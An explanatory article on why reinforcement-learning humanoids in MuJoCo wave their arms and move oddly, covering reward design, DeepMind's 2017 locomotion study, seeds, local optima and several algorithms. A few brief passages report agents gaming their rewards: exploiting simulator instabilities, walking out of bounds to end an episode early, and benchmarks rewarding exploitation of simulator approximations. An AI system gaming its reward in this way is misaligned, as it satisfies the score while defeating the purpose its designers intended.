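# Flailing arms and odd postures in simulated humanoids trained by reinforcement learning

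## Simulated humanoids and the rewards that train them

A simulated humanoid is a jointed figure with a torso, arms and legs, driven by motors inside a physics simulator. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and computer animation use these figures to study how a body can learn to walk and run. They usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements, receives a numerical score for them, and gradually shifts towards those that scored well. The trained figures often move fast and stay upright, but they wave their arms, lean, hop or drag a leg. The best-known examples come from *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017), in which the AI company DeepMind trained a humanoid to cross obstacle courses. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) listed "extraneous upper body motion, peculiar gaits, and unrealistic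 posture" among the faults of controllers produced by this kind of training.

### The body and the simulator

A standard example is the figure in *Humanoid*, a task in Gymnasium, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Each leg has a thigh, a shin and a foot, and each arm has an upper arm and a forearm. Seventeen motors turn the joints, with three at the waist, four in each leg and three in each arm. The ankles have no motors. At every time step the controlling program receives 348 numbers, which cover joint angles, velocities, the mass and inertia of the body parts, motor forces and external forces, such as the ground pushing on a foot. It receives no image of the figure.

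*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) includes two humanoids, the first with 21 joints and the second with 56, the second modelled on a person from a motion-capture database (a library of recorded human movement).

The physics simulator is usually MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, Roboti LLC developed MuJoCo, and Google DeepMind acquired it, made it free to use in October 2021 and opened the source code in May 2022. The simulator takes the body's current state and the motor commands, calculates the forces at joints and contacts, and advances the simulation by a fraction of a second. In the Gymnasium task, one step lasts 0.015 seconds. Each attempt, called an episode, begins from the starting pose and ends when the humanoid falls or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds.

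Simulated physics has errors, and Tassa and colleagues warn that learning agents are good at finding and exploiting instabilities in a simulation. They ran several learning programs on each of their tasks to catch such loopholes before release. A strange movement may therefore come from the simulated physics rather than the reward, though this is a less common explanation for waving arms than the ones below.

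### One training cycle

The policy is the rule that maps what the figure senses to motor commands. It is normally a neural network. For each motor, it assigns probabilities to a range of commands, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. This randomness lets the figure discover movements it has not tried before. The simulator then returns a new state and a single-number reward, and the program picks the next set of commands. This repeats until the episode ends.

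Training aims to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. As Peng and colleagues write it, the quantity to maximise is

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the network, rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over many episodes, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. After a batch of episodes the program asks of each action whether it turned out better than usual. It computes an advantage, Aₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ): the return that actually followed from step t, minus a learned estimate of the average return from that state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage likelier and actions with a negative advantage rarer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in both the DeepMind study and *DeepMimic*, also limits how far one update may move the policy.

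The advantage is one number for the whole body. If a good stride coincides with a raised left arm, the update makes both more likely. These coincidences tend to average out over many thousands of steps, but nothing pushes the arm towards a relaxed position unless the reward does.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) trained an early walking biped without giving the policy any examples of how people walk. Training used 1,000 batches of 50,000 simulation steps, equal to 5.8 days of walking, which a 16-core machine simulated in about two hours.

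### The parts of a locomotion reward

Rewards for walking and running mostly combine the same three parts: points for forward speed at every time step, a fixed "alive bonus" for each time step on which the figure has not fallen, and a "control cost" that subtracts points for large motor commands. A separate termination condition ends the episode, for example when the torso drops below a set height.

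The biped in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* had this reward:

r = v − 10⁻⁵‖u‖² − 10⁻⁵‖f‖² + 0.2,

with v for forward speed, u for the joint torques and f for impact forces. An episode ended when the centre of mass fell below 0.8 metres. The constant 0.2 may look idle, since the figure gets it whatever it does. But early in training a clumsy figure can lose more to the cost terms than it gains from speed, and then the best available policy is to fall over at once and stop losing points. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, passes on a colleague's story of exactly this kind, in which an agent that was supposed to navigate a room learned to walk out of bounds because a quick end scored better than a long run of penalties.

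Designers set the weights differently. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares three versions of the humanoid running task. The alive bonus is 5 in one and 2 in the others, and two of the three also penalize joints at their limits and contact between the feet. Tassa and colleagues drop termination and keep every reward between 0 and 1. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, use a target speed and add penalties for tilting the torso and straying off the line. They also note that other designers usually give the control cost a low weight, for fear that a heavy penalty will stop the figure from learning to balance, and that this low weight does little to prevent excessive torque.

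A three-step episode with invented speeds and motor commands shows how the sum works. Under the default weights of the Gymnasium task, each step earns 5 points for staying up and 1.25 points per metre per second of forward speed, and loses 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor commands. The example leaves out a small penalty for hard contacts.

| Step | Alive bonus | Forward speed | Control cost | Reward |
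|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: upright, 1.0 m/s, squared commands 0.8 | 5.00 | 1.25 | −0.08 | 6.17 |
| 2: upright, 2.0 m/s, squared commands 1.2 | 5.00 | 2.50 | −0.12 | 7.38 |
| 3: torso drops too low at 2.4 m/s, squared commands 1.0 | 0.00 | 3.00 | −0.10 | 2.90 |

The undiscounted return is 16.45. If the figure had stayed up on the third step at the same speed, that step would have earned 7.90, and up to 997 more steps could have followed. The table does not include the position of the arms, so a figure that travelled sideways with both hands above its head would also get 16.45 if its speed, torso height and squared commands were the same.

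### Dense but underspecified

Locomotion rewards like this one are dense, though people often call them sparse, perhaps because the formula is so short. "Sparse" has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning. Tassa and colleagues use it for rewards that are either 0 or 1, as in their ball-in-cup task, where the program gets 1 while the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise. Irpan contrasts such rewards with "shaped" ones, which rise as the behaviour gets closer to the goal, and gives the speed of a running figure as an example. The toy figure's reward is dense by either account, because it was different at each of the three steps and reflected how well the figure was moving.

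The reward is underspecified because it doesn't score style. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) uses that word in explaining why reward-trained humanoids look unnatural. Underspecification is independent of sparseness. A reward of 1 for crossing a finish line would be sparse and just as underspecified about the arms, and adding points for every metre on the way would fix only the sparseness. Some constraints do apply. A minimum torso height rules out crawling, a control cost applies to the arm motors, and some rewards, like that of Yu and colleagues, include an upright torso. These limits still allow many different postures and arm movements.

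Tassa and colleagues note that many movement styles solve their humanoid task, including running backwards or sideways. They left the task that way and consider this useful for studying how algorithms explore.

### Seeds and local optima

Under an open reward, chance plays a large part in which gait appears. A training run uses random numbers to set the network's starting parameters and to choose every exploratory action, and a single number, the seed, determines all of them. Runs that differ only in their seed can produce different results. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest control tasks, changing only the seed; seven runs worked and three failed. Even when training succeeds, the seed can affect the gait. When Yu and colleagues trained a four-legged figure to move at high speed, it learned to trot under some seeds and to gallop under others.

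Training can also settle in a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves although a quite different one would score higher. Irpan's example is HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane, which in one training run learned to travel on its back. He guesses that it first found, through random movement, that falling forward scored better than standing still, and then that one hard push turned the fall into a flip, which scored slightly more. From there, wriggling along upside down was probably easier to learn than getting up and running. Running would still have scored higher, but learning it would have required going through behaviour that scored worse.

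Irpan distinguishes poor local optima from reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's intended purpose. He calls reward hacking the exception and says poor local optima are much more common.

Comparing an odd gait's return with that of an ordinary-looking run on the same task can help explain the oddity. If the odd gait scores lower, the search probably stopped too soon. If the two score the same, the reward does not distinguish between them, and the random seed may have determined which one emerged. If the odd gait scores higher, the reward favours it on that body. Heess and colleagues reported the first two patterns in their humanoids. Some differences between seeds came with differences in score, and others did not.

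### What counts as odd, and how to measure it

In this literature, "odd" movement includes arms held high or whirling, a leaning torso, hopping, shuffling on bent knees, and travel sideways or backward. Yu and colleagues add jerky, over-energetic motion and a limp in a body whose two sides are identical. People judge these movements to be odd, but the reward has no term for that judgement.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested on a small scale how far people agree in such judgements. Language models wrote reward functions, and two researchers rated videos of the policies trained on them for completion (whether the task was achieved) and naturalness (whether it was achieved in the way the rater expected). The correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Most of the disagreement about naturalness came from robot arms. On HumanoidBench,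 a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were at the very bottom of the scale, and the raters were confident every time.

In the same study, nine of 67 learned policies reached more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether this was a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two controllers, one that hopped along facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable reward. The ratings are limited evidence because they came from only two people, both of them study authors. The scripted controllers don't depend on the raters' judgment, and they show directly that this reward can be high without anything a person would call walking.

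Several measures can stand in for a viewer's eye, each with a blind spot. Left-right symmetry is the simplest. Yu and colleagues use an index from gait research,

SI = 2 |L − R| / (L + R).

Here L is the mean torque at the joints of the left leg, and R is the same for the right leg. Zero means perfect symmetry, and mean torques of 10 and 12 give about 0.18. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) instead takes each foot's average time on the ground and divides the shorter by the longer. Neither formula includes the arms, so a humanoid with even strides and both arms whirling would still count as symmetric. Asymmetry can also be sensible. When Yu and colleagues gave their humanoid a 10-kilogram object to carry in its right hand, it moved more vigorously on the left to compensate.

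Energy per distance is usually measured as the cost of transport, which is the energy spent divided by the product of body weight and distance travelled. It penalises wasteful flailing, but a stiff shuffle that uses little energy could still score well.

Distance from recorded human motion is the measure closest to the ordinary meaning of "natural". Peng and colleagues made it part of the reward, but it can also be used only for evaluation. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) compares hip, knee and ankle movement with human data not used in training, and *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) combines similarity to human gait and symmetry in a single score. Choosing the right human motion for comparison is difficult. In *DreamControl* (2025), a short robot that picked up objects at shoulder height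 scored as less human-like on one such distance, and the researchers suspect this was because the people in the recordings had picked things up at waist height.

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* reports a study in which 50 people compared clips of two simulated humanoids across 45 reward-based tasks. One humanoid was trained only to maximise reward, while training had steered the other towards the movements in motion-capture recordings. Viewers judged that both did what the task required about equally often. They found the motion-capture humanoid more human-like in 83% of cases and the reward maximiser more human-like in 4%, although the reward maximiser had the higher average return, 250 against 152.

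## What DeepMind's 2017 study did and what its videos showed

Heess and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could learn to jump, crouch and turn without being rewarded specifically for any of these skills. They did not set out to study how a humanoid holds its arms. Researchers had usually obtained skills like jumping by adjusting the reward by hand or deriving it from demonstrations. The results were brittle, and a slight change to the reward could produce quite different behaviour. Hand-tuning also sidestepped what the team saw as a main problem of reinforcement learning, which is how a program can find good behaviour by itself from a limited signal. So they used a simple reward and trained the program on difficult terrain.

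They had two reasons to expect this to work. First, a course with obstacles of many sizes includes some that a beginner can get past, and practice on those prepares it for the harder ones. Second, they suspected that locomotion results are so sensitive to details of the reward because of a kind of overfitting, in which training produces an idiosyncratic way of moving that happens to work in one setting and fails elsewhere. Varied ground should widen the difference in score between such a gait and a sounder one, so training with hurdles and gaps should eliminate at least some of the strange gaits that remain after training on flat ground.

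### Bodies, courses and training

The team trained three bodies. The planar walker has a torso and two legs but no arms, and it moves only in a vertical plane, so it cannot fall sideways. The quadruped is a simple four-legged body that moves in three dimensions. The humanoid is much more complex than either, with more motors and more degrees of freedom (independent ways to move).

| | Planar walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
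|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Degrees of freedom | 9 | 12 | 28 |
| Posture terms in the reward | Torso upright, torso height | Torso upright | None |
| Variation between seeds | Same skills emerged reliably | Small | Large |

A program generated a new course for every episode. The humanoid trained on hurdles, gaps in the ground, slalom walls it had to walk around, and "variable terrain" that combined features such as ramps, hills and gaps. Some humanoids trained on a mixture of these. The planar walker's courses also had platforms hovering above the ground, which it could jump onto or crouch under.

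On many courses the obstacles grew harder towards the far end. Training can only reinforce a jump that has already succeeded, and an untrained walker almost never clears a tall hurdle by accident. To test whether the order mattered, Heess and colleagues trained one planar walker on hurdles that rose gradually along the track and another on high and low hurdles in random order. The walker trained on the gradual course improved faster, on both an easy test course and a hard one.

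The training algorithm was a distributed version of PPO. Many copies of the body ran at once on separate machines or processors. Each copy produced a proposed change to the policy, and the program applied the average of these changes.

The humanoid sensed the terrain through a grid of ground heights rather than a camera. The grid reached 5.6 metres forward, 1.2 metres back and 4 metres to either side. The humanoid also received its joint angles and velocities, and its torso's speed, acceleration and rotation. It had contact sensors on its feet and legs, and torque sensors in its leg joints. The policy therefore had more information about the legs than about the arms, and no listed sensor would have registered a hand touching a wall.

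DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence*, a look back at the project five years later, describes how the figure at first twitched at random and quickly fell over, and how it needed a large amount of data to start making progress.

### What the reward included

At each time step the humanoid received

r = min(vₓ, v_max) − 0.005(vₓ² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02.

Here vₓ is speed along the track, v_y is sideways speed, y is the distance from the centre of the track, and u is the list of motor torques.

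| Term | Effect | Size |
|---|---|---|
| min(vₓ, v_max) | Adds points for speed along the track, up to a ceiling that was usually 4 m/s | 3 m/s adds 3 points; 5 m/s adds 4 |
| −0.005(vₓ² + v_y²) | Subtracts points for horizontal speed in any direction | 4 m/s straight ahead costs 0.08 |
| −0.05y² | Subtracts points for straying from the centre | 1 metre costs 0.05; 2 metres cost 0.20 |
| −0.02‖u‖² | Squares the torque of every motor, adds the squares and subtracts a fraction of the total | Squares that sum to 5 cost 0.10 |
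| +0.02 | Alive bonus | The same at every step |

The two speed terms together make 4 m/s the best speed. Below it, each metre per second of lost speed reduces the reward by nearly a full point. Above it, extra speed earns nothing more and slightly increases the loss from the squared term. The humanoid in the videos was therefore not rewarded for sprinting as fast as its body allowed. The track penalty is mild enough to leave room for the slalom. Being 2 metres from the centre reduces the reward by about as much as slowing down by 0.2 m/s.

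In DeepMind's study, the humanoid earned only a tiny bonus for each step it stayed up, equal to the reward for moving forward at about 0.02 m/s. Under the default weights of the Gymnasium task, the corresponding bonus equals the reward for moving forward at 4 m/s. Falling in DeepMind's version reduced the total reward mainly because it ended the episode, so the humanoid could earn no more for speed.

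The reward penalized torque, including torque in the arms, so the waving can't be explained by a missing effort penalty. The penalty was small, and its size for a swinging arm depends on how much torque the swing needs. Designers often add effort penalties to discourage stray limb movement, but Peng and colleagues observed in 2018 that such additions often bring only modest improvements.

The formula has no term for the direction the humanoid faces, the lean of its torso or the position of its hands. As in Tassa and colleagues' humanoid task, running backwards would earn as much reward as running forwards at the same speed and effort.

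### The walker's reward compared

The planar walker's reward was more specific about posture:

r = 10vₓ + 0.5n_z − |Δₕ − 1.2| − 10·I[Δₕ < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖².

n_z is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down. Δₕ is the height of the torso above the feet, and the walker lost points whenever this differed from 1.2. I[Δₕ < 0.3] is 1 if the torso sinks to within 0.3 of the feet and 0 otherwise, which adds a large penalty for collapsing. The quadruped had a shorter formula, r = vₓ + 0.05n_z − 0.01‖u‖², with a term for an upright torso but none for height.

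Only the proportions within each reward matter, because training rescaled each reward by its typical spread. The walker's numbers are much larger than the others, but dividing its formula by ten gives 1 point per metre per second, 0.05 for an upright torso and 0.01 for squared torque. These are the quadruped's weights, with the two height terms added. On the same scale, the humanoid's weight on squared torque is 0.02, twice that of the other bodies. The comparison is rough, since a unit of torque isn't equivalent across bodies with different limbs and motors, but it doesn't support the idea that the humanoid had an unusually weak effort penalty.

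The posture terms were small. A walker that turned from upright to upside down would lose as much reward as if it had slowed by a tenth of a metre per second. But these terms applied at every step, and the humanoid's reward formula had no such terms.

The humanoid may have moved strangely because its reward lacked the walker's posture terms, but no humanoid was trained with those terms for comparison. The difference in bodies may also have mattered, since the humanoid had arms, had more than three times as many motors as the walker, and could topple sideways, which the walker could not. Heess and colleagues explain that the rewards differed between bodies because they had adapted formulas from earlier work, and that they did not change the reward to get different behaviour from any one body.

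The termination condition constrained the humanoid's posture, and the team tried two versions. One ended an episode when the distance between head and feet fell below 0.9 metres, and the other when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. A humanoid could avoid triggering either with its arms in the air, its torso tilted or one leg trailing. The team reports that learning was sensitive to the termination condition, as well as to the algorithm, the exploration strategy, the reward and the network's initial weights. They do not report which gaits came from which condition.

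### Many gaits from one set-up

The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as its own body, and it learned its skills reliably with different random seeds. The quadruped's results varied only a little. The humanoid's varied far more, even between runs that differed only in their seed.

Heess and colleagues had expected the humanoid's many degrees of freedom to cause problems. They write that such a body is prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification, get stuck in local optima, or both, resulting in "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits."

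Because the reward is underspecified, many different ways of coordinating the humanoid's 21 motors can satisfy it. A humanoid that crosses the hurdles with one arm raised has completed the task and isn't cheating, though the word "exploit" may suggest it is.

A humanoid could get stuck in a local optimum that involves its arms. For example, it might first stay upright by holding them out stiffly, then learn a running gait that depends on that posture. Lowering its arms a little would then make it stumble, even if relearning the whole gait with lower arms would eventually let it run faster.

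The team suspected local optima when different gaits also differed in learning speed and final performance, and equally good alternative solutions when they did not. This comparison is the study's best evidence about where the odd gaits came from. It suggests that both causes contributed, so neither a better search nor a more detailed reward alone would have dealt with every case.

The sorting is coarse, however, and the paper gives no count of the gaits in either group. Each score also covers the whole body, so when a run with flailing arms ended with a lower score than its neighbours, the cause may have been the legs rather than the arms. Equal scores don't show that the arms made no difference, because a humanoid could lose a little to arm torque and gain it back through steadier footing.

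In *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, DeepMind's blog post of 10 July about the work, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) wrote that the emergent behaviour can be very robust, but that the movements "often do not look human-like" because they have to emerge from scratch. Without an example of human movement, nothing draws training towards it, and redundancy and local optima help explain where training ends up instead. The post also introduced a companion paper that did supply examples, *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, in which Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) criticised simple rewards for producing movement that is both unlike a human's and "overly stereotyped". Stereotyped movement is compatible with the diversity between seeds, because a single trained humanoid may keep repeating its peculiar stride while one trained from another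 seed repeats a different one.

For each terrain, the team obtained several humanoids that performed well and had what they considered visually pleasing gaits. This weakens any claim that the reward forced the humanoid to flail, because the same body learned to run in a way its designers liked under the same simple kind of reward. But the designers were the only judges, and they published neither a criterion for "pleasing" nor the share of runs that met it. They also didn't say whether the pleasing gaits scored better than ugly ones on similar bodies, which would have shown whether the reward favored one kind of gait.

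The humanoid results also complicate the premise that varied terrain discourages idiosyncratic movement. The humanoids learned to jump and turn, as the team had hoped, but different seeds still produced very different styles. One plausible reason is that an obstacle favours one gait over another only if the two handle it differently. Hurdles penalise a runner that cannot lift its feet, but if two humanoids clear them at the same speed and effort, one with its arms low and the other with its arms overhead, adding more hurdles will not favour either. Heess and colleagues thought richer environments were likely to improve the quality of learned behaviour, but did not claim that environments alone would be enough.

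### How robust the gaits were

A gait that looks silly might still be good if it keeps the body up when conditions change. The team measured this robustness only for the other two bodies, the planar walker and the quadruped. They trained each on either flat ground or hurdles, then tested representative policies under changes that the policies could not observe: different friction, a rubble surface, altered motor strength, and slopes. Hurdle training tended to help, but its advantage was clear in only some of the tests.

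DeepMind's researchers built two test courses for the humanoid. One had obstacles whose statistics were quite different from those in training, and the other added see-saws and random pushes to the torso. Judging by eye, they reported "moderately large levels of robustness" and referred readers to the video. They gave no figures to show how often the humanoid fell, whether training on flat ground would have done worse, or whether humanoids with wild arms withstood the pushes better than those with quiet ones.

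### The arms on screen

The videos made the study famous. Science Space & Robots' *Google's DeepMind AI Learns How to Walk* (2017), a short blog article posted within days, found the humanoid's leg movement familiar but said that its arms went all over the place. The humanoid often flailed them in the air or held them above its head. The article added that the video never shows it using its arms to pull itself over a barrier. One commenter in *Maybe Don't Force Your Rapidly Developing AI to Play QWOP?* (2017), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, pointed out a stretch where the figure runs while rhythmically pumping one arm in the air.

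These descriptions cover more than one kind of movement. Arms held overhead may have settled into that posture early in training and stayed there. Rhythmic pumping is probably timed to the stride, and might help balance the body or simply result from its motion. Irregular flailing could have either of these explanations, or could come from corrections after a bad landing. A viewer cannot tell these possibilities apart by watching, because an arm that steadies the torso can look the same as one that merely follows it.

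The lack of climbing with the hands is less puzzling, because the reward was for progress down the track and jumping was enough to get over the hurdles. Having no contact sensors on the hands may also have made climbing harder to learn, though the team did not investigate this.

Researchers saw the same things that bloggers did. Peng and colleagues cited DeepMind's study for their list of faults, which they called severe and "sometimes humorous". DeepMind itself later described the movement patterns as unnatural, "albeit amusing", and impractical for uses such as robotics.

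Heess and colleagues chose the video's clips to highlight several ways of solving each terrain, and say that they deliberately included less visually appealing ones. The video is therefore not a random sample of trained humanoids, and counting the waving figures in it would not show how often training ends that way. The still images in the paper are also selected examples, and the blog post used its clips to illustrate "high quality movements and perseverance".

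The team also did not measure the arms. They published no range of motion for the shoulders, no separate torque figures for the arm motors, and no comparison with a human runner's arm swing. The study therefore cannot show whether the humanoids with the highest returns waved their arms more or less than the others, or how much of their torque cost came from waving.

The most direct tests of whether the arms helped would have been to lock a trained humanoid's shoulders and see whether it fell, train a humanoid without arms on the same hurdles, or raise the torque cost for the arm motors alone and compare the final speeds. Locking the shoulders would show only whether the arms helped with the gait the humanoid had already learned. Heess and colleagues reported no such tests, since they were asking whether the humanoid would get across the obstacles.

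## Gaits found on the Humanoid benchmark by different algorithms

Humanoids trained on Gymnasium's *Humanoid* task and its close relatives have learned to walk sideways and backward, to hop on one leg and, after one change to the rules, to travel without using their feet. The ground is level and empty, so obstacles can't explain these movements. The task gives a wider sample of gaits than DeepMind's video. DeepMind trained all its humanoids with PPO and chose which ones to show, while researchers have trained the *Humanoid* body with many algorithms, and one group repeated its training with a hundred different seeds.

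### What 6,000 points requires

Written as a formula, the task's default reward for each time step is

r = 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖u‖² − c.

Here v is forward speed, u is the list of motor torques, and c is the small contact penalty. The humanoid gets the 5 points only while the centre of its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground, and Gymnasium ends the episode when the torso leaves that range. The torso starts at 1.4 metres, so the humanoid can crouch or bend its knees deeply and stay within the range. Like DeepMind's reward, this one has no penalty for facing backward.

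Each torque must lie between −0.4 and 0.4. If all 17 motors pushed at their limit, the control cost would be 0.1 × 17 × 0.16, or about 0.27 points per step, roughly 5% of the alive bonus. The 0.1 weight is a practical setting, not an estimate of the burden of effort on a real walker. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a guide from the task's maintainers, recommends that people who load their own robot start with a control cost of zero and raise it as needed.

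A humanoid that stands still for the full 1,000 steps therefore earns almost 5,000 points. Earlier researchers had used a return of 2,500 or 5,280 as the threshold for success. For this reason, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), of the University of California, Berkeley, did not think reaching either threshold showed much about locomotion. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, they used 6,000, as a team at OpenAI had before them.

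The table shows the speeds these returns imply if the humanoid stays up for all 1,000 steps (15 seconds). The true speeds would be slightly higher because the conversion ignores the two penalties. The last row is for the highest return that Mania and colleagues reached.

| Return | Points beyond standing still | Average speed needed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | None | 0 m/s | 0 m |
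| 5,280 | 280 | 0.22 m/s | 3.4 m |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 m/s | 12 m |
| 11,600 | 6,600 | 5.28 m/s | 79 m |

A humanoid could score 6,000 points at about 1.02 m/s, a slow walk, even with every motor at its limit throughout. One that reaches this score has covered some 12 metres without letting its torso drop, but it could have done so facing sideways or on one leg. A return of 11,600 requires the speed of a good runner.

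### Random changes to the parameters or to the actions

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) trained the humanoid by making random changes to the policy's parameters and moving the parameters towards the versions that scored best. Training took under ten minutes with 1,440 parallel processes. The humanoids learned many different gaits, including walking sideways and backward. The team had never seen such gaits with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an earlier relative of PPO that also limits how far one update may change the policy. They took this as a sign that the two methods explore differently.

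TRPO and PPO explore by adding randomness to the actions. On the Gymnasium task the motors get new commands about 67 times a second, and each command has its own random part. Evolution strategies put the randomness in the parameters instead. The program makes many copies of the policy, adds a different set of random numbers to each copy, and lets each copy control the humanoid for a whole episode. Then it updates the original policy:

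θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ.

θ is the list of parameters, εᵢ is the random change made to copy i, and Fᵢ is the return that copy earned. The number of copies is n, σ sets the size of the random changes, and α sets the size of the update. The sum pulls the parameters towards changes that came with high returns.

A change to the parameters might make the left hip push a little harder whenever the torso tilts forward. This change lasts for the whole episode and acts at every stride. The humanoid might veer or turn, and the return then measures how well it travels in its new orientation. With noise in the actions, the hip pushes too hard at one moment and too softly at the next. Most of these errors cancel, so the humanoid jitters around its existing gait. It would need a long run of matching errors to turn round and walk backward. This is a plausible reason for the difference the team saw, though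 they did not test it by changing only the type of noise.

Their mathematical analysis supports this. TRPO and PPO are policy gradient methods, which use sampled actions to estimate how a small change in the parameters would affect the return. In the simplest such method, the estimate contains one random term for every time step, so its variance grows almost in proportion to the length of the episode. The corresponding term in evolution strategies does not grow with length, because the parameters are randomly changed only once per episode. Policy gradient methods usually reduce the variance by discounting later rewards or using a learned estimate of future reward, but Salimans and colleagues warn that both can bias the result when actions have long-lasting effects. A change of gait is likely to have such effects, since a humanoid that turns sideways may lose speed for many steps before it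 benefits.

The comparison with TRPO is based only on the runs that the team happened to watch, and a rare gait could easily be absent from a small number of runs. Noise in the parameters also isn't necessary for variety. DeepMind's humanoids explored through their actions and developed very different gaits, although they had a different body, a different reward and much harder ground.

### A hundred runs of random search

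Mania and colleagues wanted the simplest method that could solve the standard tasks, so they replaced the neural network with a linear policy, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. In the current version of the task, with 348 readings and 17 motors, such a policy would have 5,916 weights.

The training method, augmented random search, is a close relative of evolution strategies. It picks a random change δ to the table of weights M and tests the change in both directions, once added and once subtracted. After testing many such pairs it makes the update

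M ← M + (α / bσ_R) Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ,

where r₊ and r₋ are the returns from the two tests, b is the number of changes used, and σ_R is the standard deviation of those returns. If adding a change earned 900 points and subtracting it earned 400, the weights move in the direction of the addition. The division by σ_R matters on the humanoid because a fast runner is easy to upset. Late in training, a small change can make it fall early and lose thousands of points, and without the correction the updates would become about a thousand times larger than at the start.

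The method also rescales each sensor reading using its average and spread, so that large readings don't dominate. Without this step, the researchers could not train a linear policy for the humanoid.

The researchers subtracted the alive bonus during training and restored it only to measure the results, which affects how their gaits compare with other people's. Under the standard reward, random search tended to find policies that made the simulated figures stand still for a thousand steps. The researchers called these policies likely local optima. Standing is safe and earns 5 points a step, while an early attempt to walk usually ends in a fall. Without the bonus, their humanoids learned from speed, the penalties and the risk of termination, much as DeepMind's had with a bonus of only 0.02.

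They suspect that designers included the bonus to help policies with random actions, which keep moving whether or not movement is rewarded. If so, the same term helps one type of algorithm but traps another. The number of gaits found in these runs would then depend on the type of algorithm as well as on the reward formula.

With the bonus removed, the team trained the humanoid with 100 seeds. On one machine with 48 processors, a quarter of the runs reached 6,000 points within 13 minutes, half within 21 minutes and three quarters within 45 minutes. On seeds that were slow to train, some humanoids learned to hop on one leg, some to walk backward and some to move in a swirling motion.

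Some of the seeds that missed high rewards would reach them with more training, and others led to a local optimum. This fits DeepMind's results, where some odd gaits came with slower learning and lower scores. A weighted sum of sensor readings was enough to produce odd gaits, so a large neural network isn't needed.

The number of odd gaits is harder to determine. In the introduction to the conference version of *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht say that they measured how often their method finds suboptimal gaits. The main text gives the spread of rewards over the 100 seeds and a success rate of about 70% for most tasks, including the humanoid, but not how many humanoids hopped, walked backward or swirled. The closest figure is a count of slow runs. Recht's survey *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that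 training was slow on almost a quarter of the seeds and that those seeds gave "rather peculiar gaits".

Odd gaits were not limited to a quarter of the results. In a blog post about the work, Recht showed four gaits that had scored over 6,000 points and remarked that none looked particularly realistic. He said the best humanoid, with 11,600 points, had a "very goofy gait". That score was higher than any the team had seen in the literature, but it was not from a typical run. It came from the tuning stage, where the researchers tried many settings on three seeds and kept the highest result.

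The four gaits add little to what the arithmetic already suggests, since a slow walk is enough to score 6,000 points. The goofy gait of the humanoid with the highest score on record is better evidence. A search that stopped too early could explain a low score, but a gait that set the record can't have put the humanoid at much of a disadvantage compared with anything found up to then. A better gait could still exist, since Mania and colleagues point out that the maximum reward on these tasks is unknown. They also showed no ordinary-looking runner with a similar score, so the result doesn't settle whether the goofiness helped the humanoid run or did no harm.

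Recht attributed the odd gaits to the simulator. MuJoCo smooths contact forces to run quickly, and he thought the champion's gait might not work in reality. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* he went further and wrote that these benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning reasonable ways to walk. This could well explain strange footwork, because the smoothing acts at the feet, but it is less convincing for arms that touch nothing. A direct test would be to replay the same policy with stiffer contacts, or in a second simulator, and check whether the humanoid still runs.

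### The same reward under PPO, SAC and TD3

Mania and colleagues could only use published scores to compare random search with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), and they had none for this humanoid. The PPO paper did not report results on it, and the SAC paper used a different version of the task. Even a full set of scores would not have described the gaits.

*LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for training simulated bodies to copy recorded movement, allows a more informative comparison. It reports a test of PPO, SAC and TD3 on a model of the Unitree H1 humanoid robot. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a policy that gives one definite command in each state, and explores by adding noise to that command. All three algorithms had to copy the same 13 movement clips, including walking, running and squatting, with five seeds per clip. PPO reached an average return of about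 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080. Episodes lasted about 900 to 925 steps under all three.

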